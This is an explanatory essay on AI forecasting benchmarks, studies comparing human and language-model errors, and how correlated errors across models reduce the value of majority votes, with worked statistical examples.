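In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 41% of the time. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, because a test like this can miss a real difference when there are too few data.

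### Objections to the claim of parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that AI systems kept improving while the human score they were compared with had not been updated since 2024. The institute had already warned in its announcement that the comparison relied on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but doesn't seem to have published any results by early December. Its list of upcoming changes did not include a new survey of the public, whose forecasts are just as old.

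Good Judgment's other complaint, that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let them discuss their forecasts in the second half. But the groups were small, with an average of eight people per question. Good Judgment's basic paid service typically uses at least 16, who can also update their forecasts as news arrives, according to its earlier *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

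A new round may not give a purely human baseline either. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, notes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis.

#### Copied market prices

The institute itself reported that some models did well on market questions by repeating the price they were shown. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Its score of 0.101 in October 2025 is therefore weaker evidence of its forecasting ability than it appears. The institute keeps a separate leaderboard for models that don't see the prices.

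Copying the market price doesn't explain the best results in 2026, though. Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get on market questions by always submitting the displayed price. Converted back from the leaderboard's newer 0–100 scale, that score is about 0.085. The superforecasters scored about 0.060 and Cassi's system 0.055, so both seem to have improved on the price. But of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price.

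Seeing the market price greatly improved ordinary models' forecasts. On market questions, the institute's own test models typically scored about 0.24 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and about 0.10 with it. The market questions given to people in 2024 also included the price, which may explain much of the public's good score on them.

Cassi's system also uses prices openly. When its forecast differs a lot from the market's, a language model reviews the forecast and may adjust it. This improved an earlier version's overall Brier score by nearly 0.01, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. This is a sensible way to forecast, but it works only if people have already bet on the question. Someone who asks about their own business or family usually has no market to consult.

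#### Questions that favour data lookup

Half of the overall score comes from dataset questions, where a model can quickly look up past figures and calculate how often something happens. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a rival AI system, criticised ForecastBench for including questions about chess players' ratings. The institute agrees that models may have an advantage on dataset questions, and considers market questions a better test of judgment in some ways. It therefore emphasised that Cassi's system had also overtaken the superforecasters on market questions.

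Good Judgment replied that many market questions are also dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the examples support its point. The comparison with the public is still fair, because if people ask a chatbot such questions, its speed at finding data is a real advantage over asking a friend. But the results may not hold for a sudden political crisis with few precedents.

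#### Repeated entries and luck

New systems enter every two weeks, so one of them may eventually beat the superforecasters by luck. Dominus's analysis shows how easily this could happen. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market price. If all 90 were as good as the price, and each had a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better, about two would do so by chance. Two entries did look significantly better, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, but neither result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

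Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who earned their reputation in earlier tournaments. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it was doing well on the same leaderboard.

The institute waits 50 days before adding a system to its main leaderboard, so that enough questions have resolved. This makes a short lucky run less likely to count, but doesn't remove the advantage of having many entries. Early rankings can mislead. Good Judgment pointed out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, and only one still did in April. By July, 17 entries ranked above them, but that leaderboard covers only dataset questions. The institute concluded that its results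 fitted parity better than a win for AI.

### Contests on the same questions

Another series of contests avoids several of these problems. In early 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus had ten of its professional forecasters answer 99 of the questions it gave to AI bots, and hid their forecasts from the bots. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the AI team by their results on other questions, so lucky answers on these 99 couldn't get a bot onto the team.

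On Metaculus's own score, zero means the two teams did equally well and a negative number means the Pros did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 but only −1.25 in spring 2026 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer contest. The Pros' small leads in spring and summer 2026 were not statistically significant. Because people and bots answered the same questions in the same period, these results are better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench's extrapolation from 2024.

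The results of these contests also depend heavily on whether individuals are compared with individuals and teams with teams. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that ForecastBench compares a single model with a crowd of superforecasters. At Metaculus, the bot and Pro teams were nearly level in spring, but nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot. In summer, four Pros beat every bot. Adding more bots to a team didn't always help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08 in summer, far worse than a team of the best ten.

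No ordinary people took part, so the evidence that models forecast better than the public still comes mainly from ForecastBench. That evidence is fairly strong, because models had to beat a crowd's median forecast and have improved a lot since doing so. It is strongest for short-term yes-or-no questions with plenty of data.

It also applies less directly to somebody typing a question into a chatbot. Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised systems. He also reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. A conditional question asks, for example, how a Democratic election victory would affect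 the chance of a stock market crash. Many practical questions are conditional, because people want to know what will happen if they choose one option over another.

Alexander writes that human and AI forecasters have both underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. As an example, he says that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

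## Studies of whether models and people make the same mistakes

Accuracy and Brier scores show how many mistakes people and models make, or how costly they are, but not whether they make the same ones. Amodei's remark that models hallucinate "in more surprising ways" suggests that they don't. The claim that models fail in ways people do not could mean any of three things:

- Different questions: models get questions wrong that people usually get right, and the reverse.
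- Different wrong answers: people and models miss the same question but answer it differently.
- Different process: people and models arrive at their answers by different routes, even when the answers match.

Someone using a chatbot has most reason to care about which questions it gets wrong and what wrong answers it gives. If models miss different questions from people, users can't rely on their own sense of what is hard when they decide what to check. If models give different wrong answers from people, their mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. How a model reaches its answers matters less directly, through its effect on which questions the model will get wrong in future.

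### Error consistency

Two sources that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore proposed a measure called error consistency, which is how far two sources are right and wrong on the same questions beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong should be

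expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares this with the agreement that researchers observe:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 1 means the two sources are right and wrong on exactly the same questions, and a κ of 0 means their right and wrong answers overlap no more than chance would predict. A κ below 0 means each source tends to be right where the other is wrong.

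Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 questions right, as follows:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 8 | 12 |

They agree on 84 questions. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, so κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that for equally accurate sources, a κ of 0.5 is what we would see if the model copied the person's result, right or wrong, on half of the questions and answered independently on the rest.

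When one source is much more accurate than the other, κ can't be high. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the person gets 70 right and the model 95, and the person also misses all five that the model misses. They are both right on 70 questions and both wrong on five, so they agree on only 75, and κ is 0.22. A model can therefore appear unlike people on this measure simply because it is more accurate than they are.

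The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 questions, the 95% confidence interval around κ spans about 0.2. κ also can't show whether two sources give the same wrong answer, because it is based only on whether each answer is right.

Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency (κ) to compare people with older image-recognition networks. People agreed with one another fairly well about which pictures were hard, and the networks agreed with one another even more. But κ between people and networks was close to zero in two of the three experiments with altered images. Klein and colleagues reanalysed later data of this kind and found that the gap between people and machines held up, although many of the differences between networks did not.

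Low error consistency suggests that two sources work differently, but high consistency doesn't prove that they work the same way. For example, two computer programs can sort a list by different methods and produce identical results.

### Everyday problems that people and models both get wrong

The best evidence for similarity comes from questions about everyday cause and effect. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave the same short scenarios to 142 people and 46 language models. One scenario says that soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, then asks whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The answer scored as correct is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove. People and models often got this wrong, though both did well when the soup was on the stove. Both also did well at inferring that someone who makes a wagon move by pushing it is probably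 behind it, but tended to say that a person sitting in a wagon could move it by pushing on it.

People got 71% of the questions right, when guessing would have given 50%. Across 22 groups of questions, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with how strongly Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model, preferred the right answer. But this was the closest match out of 46 models, and Gemma got only 61% right. DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%) did much better than people and resembled them less.

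Some of this loss of resemblance is unavoidable, since a model that makes few mistakes can't share many of people's mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan note that the best models avoided errors that people often made. On these questions, being unlike people was mostly an advantage, so the models most like people were not the ones to rely on.

Changing one irrelevant word could greatly change people's answers. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1% said that the stew would get colder. Gemma was even more sensitive to such changes. Its answers to these one-word variants correlated with people's at 0.40, so they resembled people's answers much less on individual questions than on broad groups of questions.

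Some of these answers may not be mistakes. Someone who reads about stew and a stove may reasonably assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention the stove. The researchers accept that the scenarios are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked only which of two endings was more likely. They also tested 70 more people, who tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same questions again. Some of them defended their answers. That makes carelessness an unlikely explanation, but people would also repeat an answer that came from a sensible reading of the story. In such cases the models may interpret the stories as people do, rather than share their errors.

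Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for evidence of how the model reached its answers by examining its attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information between words. Some heads responded mainly to the objects in a scenario, such as a painting or a mountain, and others to the relation between them, such as "north of" or "south of". Switching off the object heads made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

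They conclude that models give human-like answers because they match patterns in the content, and that people probably do much the same. Experiments directly support the first conclusion, but the second is inferred from similar behaviour, because researchers cannot switch off parts of the participants' brains to test it. The inference could be wrong, since two systems can make the same errors for different reasons.

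### Fallacies that a theory of human reasoning predicts

Researchers can also start from a theory of which mistakes people make. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the erotetic theory of reasoning, according to which people treat information as a question with several possible answers and then drop some of those answers too early.

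In one of their examples, about cards, either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because Sally could have a king while John has a queen and somebody else has a jack. But in earlier research about 60% of people said that it did. According to the theory, Sally's king reminds them of the first possibility, so they forget about the second.

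The researchers used software based on the theory to generate 383 problems for which it predicted a fallacy, and gave them to 38 models. They set the problems in unfamiliar stories, such as one about an alchemist studying "cosmic dust", so that the models couldn't rely on remembered answers. On average, the models answered 40.6% of the problems correctly.

Models that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, did not get more of these problems right. But a larger share of their wrong answers were fallacies the theory predicted (a rank correlation of 0.36). Reversing the order of the premises, which makes no logical difference but is known to affect people, also helped many models. It turned 50% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fallacies and 68% of GPT-4.5's into correct answers.

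Studdiford and Lupyan found that their strongest models were less like people, but both results could be true of the same models because the two studies measured different things. If a weak model makes 40 errors, 10 of which are typical human ones, and a strong model makes 10 errors, 5 of which are, the share of human-like errors doubles from 25% to 50% while the number of mistakes shared with people halves from 10 to 5. The two studies also used very different problems.

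Richardson and colleagues didn't give their 383 problems to any people, so the comparison depends on the theory being right about how people would answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers limited how long the reasoning models could think. The correlation is moderate, and the researchers mention that stronger models may have trained on more human reasoning, including fallacies, which could explain it.

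### Similar errors on different puzzles

A more detailed comparison used ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which test-takers must work out a hidden rule. They draw their answers cell by cell, so a wrong answer can reveal which rule they applied. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the rules behind thousands of wrong answers. The human answers came from the H-ARC study, and the others came from two openly available models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

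For each wrong answer, the researchers started with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. They asked a language model to suggest small edits to the program, ran each edited version, and kept only those that produced exactly the same wrong grid. They found at least one such version for 49% of the people's wrong answers they analysed and for 51% to 63% of the models'.

In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the odd one out red and every other shape blue. In the first two examples, the odd one out is also the rightmost shape. The most common wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red, although the third example rules this out.

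Using the wrong feature in this way was the most common type of error for both people and models. It accounted for about 45% of the human errors that the researchers could rebuild as programs and 43% to 64% of the models', though the model figures come from a smaller set of puzzles. People and models also tended to use rules that were simpler than the right one or fitted only some of the examples.

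The researchers then used the rebuilt programs to train statistical classifiers to tell human errors from model errors on the same puzzle. Given one of each, guessing at random would identify the model's error half the time. For GPT-OSS at low and medium effort, which did worse than people, the classifiers were right 68% to 77% of the time. For Qwen and for GPT-OSS at high effort, which did better than people, the rate was only 57% to 63%, not reliably better than guessing. The classifiers were given only rough features of each program, so a finer analysis might separate human and model errors more easily.

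People and models differed in which puzzles they failed. Across 400 puzzles, the correlation between people's success rate and a model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between one model and another. A model is therefore only slightly more likely to solve a puzzle that most people solve than it is to solve an average puzzle.

The figures for models probably overstate how much those models have in common, because three of the four "models" were GPT-OSS at different levels of effort. The human success rates come from about ten people per puzzle, which adds noise and lowers the correlation, but it would take a lot of noise to reduce a close match to 0.3.

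On these puzzles, models and people differed much more in which questions they got wrong than in the kind of wrong answer they gave. This is awkward for users, because a model's wrong answer looks like an ordinary human mistake but may come on a puzzle where nobody would have expected one. It is uncertain how far this applies to the best current models, since they solve nearly all of these puzzles.

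### Model errors that resemble one another

Students' mistakes in mathematics seem to be more varied than models'. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 answers to 14 exam problems from high-school students and another 224 from a range of models. The researchers marked the passages that contained errors and used software to map them so that passages with similar meanings were close together.

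The models' errors formed tighter groups than the students' errors. On a scale where 1 means the groups are completely separate and 0 means they overlap, the models' errors scored 0.518 and the students' 0.334. The models' errors were also closer to their nearest neighbours, at an average distance of 0.114, compared with 0.176 for the students'.

Students' errors were also harder for AI graders. Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points away from the expert's mark on 28.7% of the students' answers, but only 12.8% of the models'. When a second person re-marked 50 of the students' answers, they never differed from the expert by that much. After another model rewrote 72 of the students' answers that the AI had badly misjudged, putting them in a standard style, the AI still misjudged 89% of them.

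A serious problem with treating these as typical model errors is that the prompt told the models to write as students. Some of the mistakes may be imitations of a struggling student's, and stock imitations would naturally resemble one another. The student answers also came from many different people, while the same few models wrote many answers each. With only 14 problems, the result may not hold for mathematics in general. Mao and colleagues show fairly convincingly that these two sets of errors differ, but their study provides weaker evidence about the mistakes models make when asked for correct answers.

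Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of imitation, and models often make the same mistake on them too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one large set of tests, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 of 46 hard science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Chance alone would have produced about five matches, allowing for each model's general preference for certain options. These figures have no human equivalent, though. Test writers try to make wrong options tempting, so two people who are both wrong may often choose the same one too.

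### Rewordings that affect models but not people

Critics often show that models fail when someone slightly changes a familiar puzzle. *Phantom Recall* (2025) tested 11 models on well-known logic puzzles and altered versions of them. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered ones, often because they gave the solution they remembered from the original. The paper describes one altered puzzle as something a human could solve instantly. That may well be true, but such claims need testing, because few people would have guessed before the stew experiment that almost everyone would give the "wrong" answer.

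*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. The remedy is to give people and models the same reworded questions.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on moral dilemmas. Such dilemmas often have no agreed answer, but someone who answers "no" both when asked whether to report a colleague and when asked whether to keep quiet is contradicting themselves, and the two answers can't both be good advice. In a study with 490 participants, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, and people did not. The models also preferred doing nothing to taking action more strongly than people did. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden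 biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models showed both biases again in more realistic dilemmas, while the human participants did not.

This is better evidence of an error specific to machines than altered puzzles are, because people faced the same change of wording and it didn't affect them in the same way. But models share some of people's sensitivity to how a moral question is described. Many people will divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, but won't push somebody in front of it for the same result. *A moral Turing test* found that two old GPT-3.5 models showed this pattern too.

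So rewording can expose errors that only models make, errors that people make too, or answers that may not be errors at all, as with the stew. Researchers can't tell which they have found unless they also test people.

### Performance and competence

Even a mistake that only models make may not show that they lack the relevant ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a person or machine knows or can work out, and performance, which is what they do in a particular situation. For example, babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float, which suggests that they know it should fall.

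Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines should allow for their different limitations. One way to do this is to give people the same limitations as the machine. Some image-recognition networks confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These errors are less strange than they look, because the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels that had no option for a mere pattern. When researchers made people choose from labels on the same list, the people chose the network's label more often than chance would predict.

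Some differences between people and models remain even when the test is fair. People can easily learn to judge whether two shapes are the same, but nine networks that researchers had trained on this task did little or no better than guessing. Firestone accepts that networks of that kind probably really did lack the ability.

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction to language models. In one study, people beat models at choosing the right verb form in sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

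A second case is harder to settle. Models can solve letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABD, what does MNO become?", but they did worse when researchers rearranged the alphabet. Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the rearranged version requires counting along the alphabet, which the models were bad at unless they could run code. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people have to keep track of positions too, but can look back at the rearranged alphabet as they go.

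If Webb and colleagues are right, the models could reason by analogy even when they answered incorrectly. But a user without the code tool still gets a wrong answer. Distinguishing performance from competence helps users mainly when it shows them something they can change. Giving a model more time to reason, showing it an example or letting it run code may fix a mistake caused by the situation, but is unlikely to give it an ability it lacks.

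The distinction also applies to people. Studdiford and Lupyan argue that their participants' errors were too consistent and predictable to dismiss as slips in performance. Critics apply a double standard if they treat the same error as a slip in a person but as proof of incompetence in a model.

A model's process can also differ from ours without being worse. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that has learned a general method of addition unlike the one people use. It would still be competent at addition, whereas a model that had memorised a huge list of sums would not be, because it would fail on sums missing from the list. Trust should depend on whether the process works on new questions.

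### Signs that a model may be wrong

People have a lot of practice at judging when another person is likely to be wrong. If a student fails an easy step, the teacher will doubt the harder steps that follow, and a colleague who hesitates is often unsure. These signs work because most people find roughly the same things hard, and people often show their doubts.

People's sense of which questions are hard is less reliable for models than for other people. LeGris and colleagues found that how many people solved a puzzle was a poor guide to whether a model would. A model that solves a hard problem may still fail an easier one, and failing a step that looks easy doesn't show that the rest of its work is bad. Selective deference, as in the earlier example with two types of question, works only if users can recognise the type that the model gets wrong. Their own sense of difficulty isn't enough,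 so they need to know how the model has done on similar questions.

Consistent answers from a model aren't very reassuring either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that the wrong answers GPT-4.1 shared with the Claude models were ones each model gave fairly consistently when asked repeatedly. A user who checked an answer by asking again would often have received the same wrong one.

Changing the question may reveal more than repeating it. Someone who asks a model whether to accept a job offer could ask in a new conversation whether to turn it down, which would expose a tendency to answer "no" to everything. Someone who gives the model a set of facts to reason from could reorder them, a change that corrected half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's predicted fallacies. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong and the user has a reason to check further. The user learns less when the answers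 agree, because some errors persist however the question is worded.

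## Why errors shared across models and users matter

If millions of people ask the same model the same question, they may all make the same mistake, whereas people who work out the answer themselves make at least some different ones. A model can therefore be more accurate than every one of its users and still leave them, as a group, with a worse answer than they would have reached without it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

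The argument rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. It concerns a group that votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives two conditions:

- Competence: every member has the same chance of being right, and it is above 50%.
- Independence: whether one member is right tells us nothing about whether the others are.

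If both conditions hold, the majority's chance of being right increases as the group grows (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

Suppose 101 independent people each have a 60% chance of being right. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101, ≈ 98%

A single source that is right 85% of the time is 25 points more accurate than each of these people, but 13 points less accurate than their majority. Even the majority of just 27 such people would be slightly more accurate than the source.

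Now suppose they start consulting it. The encyclopedia mentions a classic model in which each person copies an "opinion leader" with some probability. If people copy the 85% source at random and otherwise rely on their own judgment, the results for 101 people are:

| How often each person copies | Each person is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 98% |
| 10% of the time | 62.5% | 97% |
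| 20% of the time | 65% | 90% |
| 50% of the time | 72.5% | 85% |
| Always | 85% | 85% |

Copying from a shared source makes each person more accurate but the majority less accurate. Once people copy more than a sixth of the time, the majority will probably be wrong whenever the source is wrong, because too few people will reach the right answer on their own to outvote the mistake.

This loss matters most when somebody pools the answers, as in an election or a market. If 1,000 people each decide for themselves whether to take a painkiller, the source raises the average number of right decisions from 600 to 850, however correlated the errors are. But everyone is now wrong on the same 15% of questions. That could be worse than scattered errors if simultaneous mistakes do extra damage, as when everybody sells the same shares, or if people count on friends and colleagues to notice when they are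 wrong.

### The effective number of judgments

Real judgments are rarely independent. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *LIMITS FOR THE PRECISION AND VALUE OF INFORMATION FROM DEPENDENT SOURCES*, described how a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n judgments have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

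σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent judgments has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judgments:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent judgments among 1,000 with a correlation of 0.05 is 1,000 / 50.95, or about 20. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 1,000 / 500.5, or about 2. Adding more people hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

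The formula assumes that all pairs of judgments are equally correlated and that every judgment has the same variance and weight. It describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to majority votes. It also leaves out how good each judgment is, and two judgments from an excellent source may be worth more than 20 from a poor one.

In the example above, if people who are right 60% of the time have errors with a correlation of 0.05, then 1,000 of them are only about as accurate as 20 independent people. Their majority would be right roughly 82% of the time, slightly less often than the 85% source. The crowd would be more accurate than the source only if the correlation were below about 0.04, so the 98% figure depends heavily on people's errors being nearly independent, which may not be true of real people.

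### How often models make the same mistake

Switching between models would restore some independence if they made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues tested this with answers from two public leaderboards. The 60% figure mentioned earlier comes from the first, which covered 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions. It is how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Picking wrong options at random would have given 33%. On the second, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies.

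Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They adapted error consistency to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model gave to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

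Both studies therefore suggest that stronger models agree more when they are wrong. Faulty answer keys could account for part of this. If the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will appear to make the same mistake, and because strong models make few errors, such cases make up a larger share of them. But shared errors also appear where faulty keys explain little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65 between models, after adjustments for extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the average error per question by only about 5%.

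In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine models with independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

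Even the strongest models may not make errors independently. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used six of them to judge which of two AI responses was better. On one test, their errors had a correlation of 0.44, so the six judgments together provided about as much information as 1.9 independent votes. Errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between two versions of Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and a weaker open-weight one was only 0.07, so adding a weaker model to a panel may sometimes help more than adding another leading one. The gap in accuracy may partly explain that low figure, because it limits how closely two sets of errors can match.

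A majority vote among models can be less accurate than one of the models voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and that option often won the vote. Users can follow the best model only if they know which one it is.

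#### Forecasts and open-ended answers

The pattern also appears in forecasting. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) put ten agents running on the same model into a simulated market and found that they were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. In separate runs, errors correlated at 0.68 within a model and 0.40 between models, so ten different models would be worth about 2.2 independent forecasters.

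*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions, and concludes that the three behave almost like a single forecaster. The correlation probably overstates how many mistakes they share, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither had picked up a false belief from the other or from a common source.

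*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of similarity between models, measured how alike their responses were, not whether they made the same errors. It gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. On a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning, different models' responses to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Randomly paired responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

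Responses to different requests are a weak comparison, though. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that even responses expressing different ideas typically scored about 0.7 for similarity if they answered the same request. The original study's pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs, so some extra similarity remained. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. Many people might choose a river too, but neither study asked any. The Hivemind result is therefore a reason to worry about creative variety, but it provides little evidence about whether models share false beliefs.

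#### Agreement between chatbots

These correlations matter to anyone who checks one chatbot against another. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculated that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but there is a 61% chance that at least two advisers will be on each side. Constant agreement therefore suggests either easy questions or shared errors. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues also cite experiments in which people often treated correlated signals as independent, so users may well find agreement between chatbots more convincing than they should.

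Firms that use different models may also make similar decisions. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case their low rankings were correct. But an applicant whom the models wrongly rank low has little chance of getting an interview at any firm.

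### People's errors are correlated too

People don't satisfy Condorcet's conditions either, because they read the same news, learn from similar textbooks and share many biases. Secret ballots don't solve this, since people can make the same mistake for the same reason without talking to each other. Talking can also make shared errors worse. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) cites research in which social influence amplified them.

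Shared causes of error also limit how accurate a very large crowd can be. Suppose people have a 70% chance of being right on four fifths of questions, but only a 20% chance on the rest, where the evidence they have all seen is misleading. Each person is right 60% of the time on average. The majority of a large crowd is right on nearly all of the ordinary questions but almost none of the misleading ones, so it is right about 80% of the time, less often than the 85% source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a more realistic version of Condorcet's theorem, in which even an enormous group is fallible because it can do no better than the evidence its members share.

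Few studies directly compare the correlation among people's errors with the correlation among models' errors. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. By the effective-number formula, a human crowd, however large, would be worth at most about three to ten independent people. That is better than a panel of models with a correlation of 0.4, which can never be worth more than 2.5, but far below the thousands of independent minds one might expect from the jury theorem.

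Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This comparison favours people, because Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. A mistake that most people make therefore counts as a right answer, and a model that avoids it is marked wrong.

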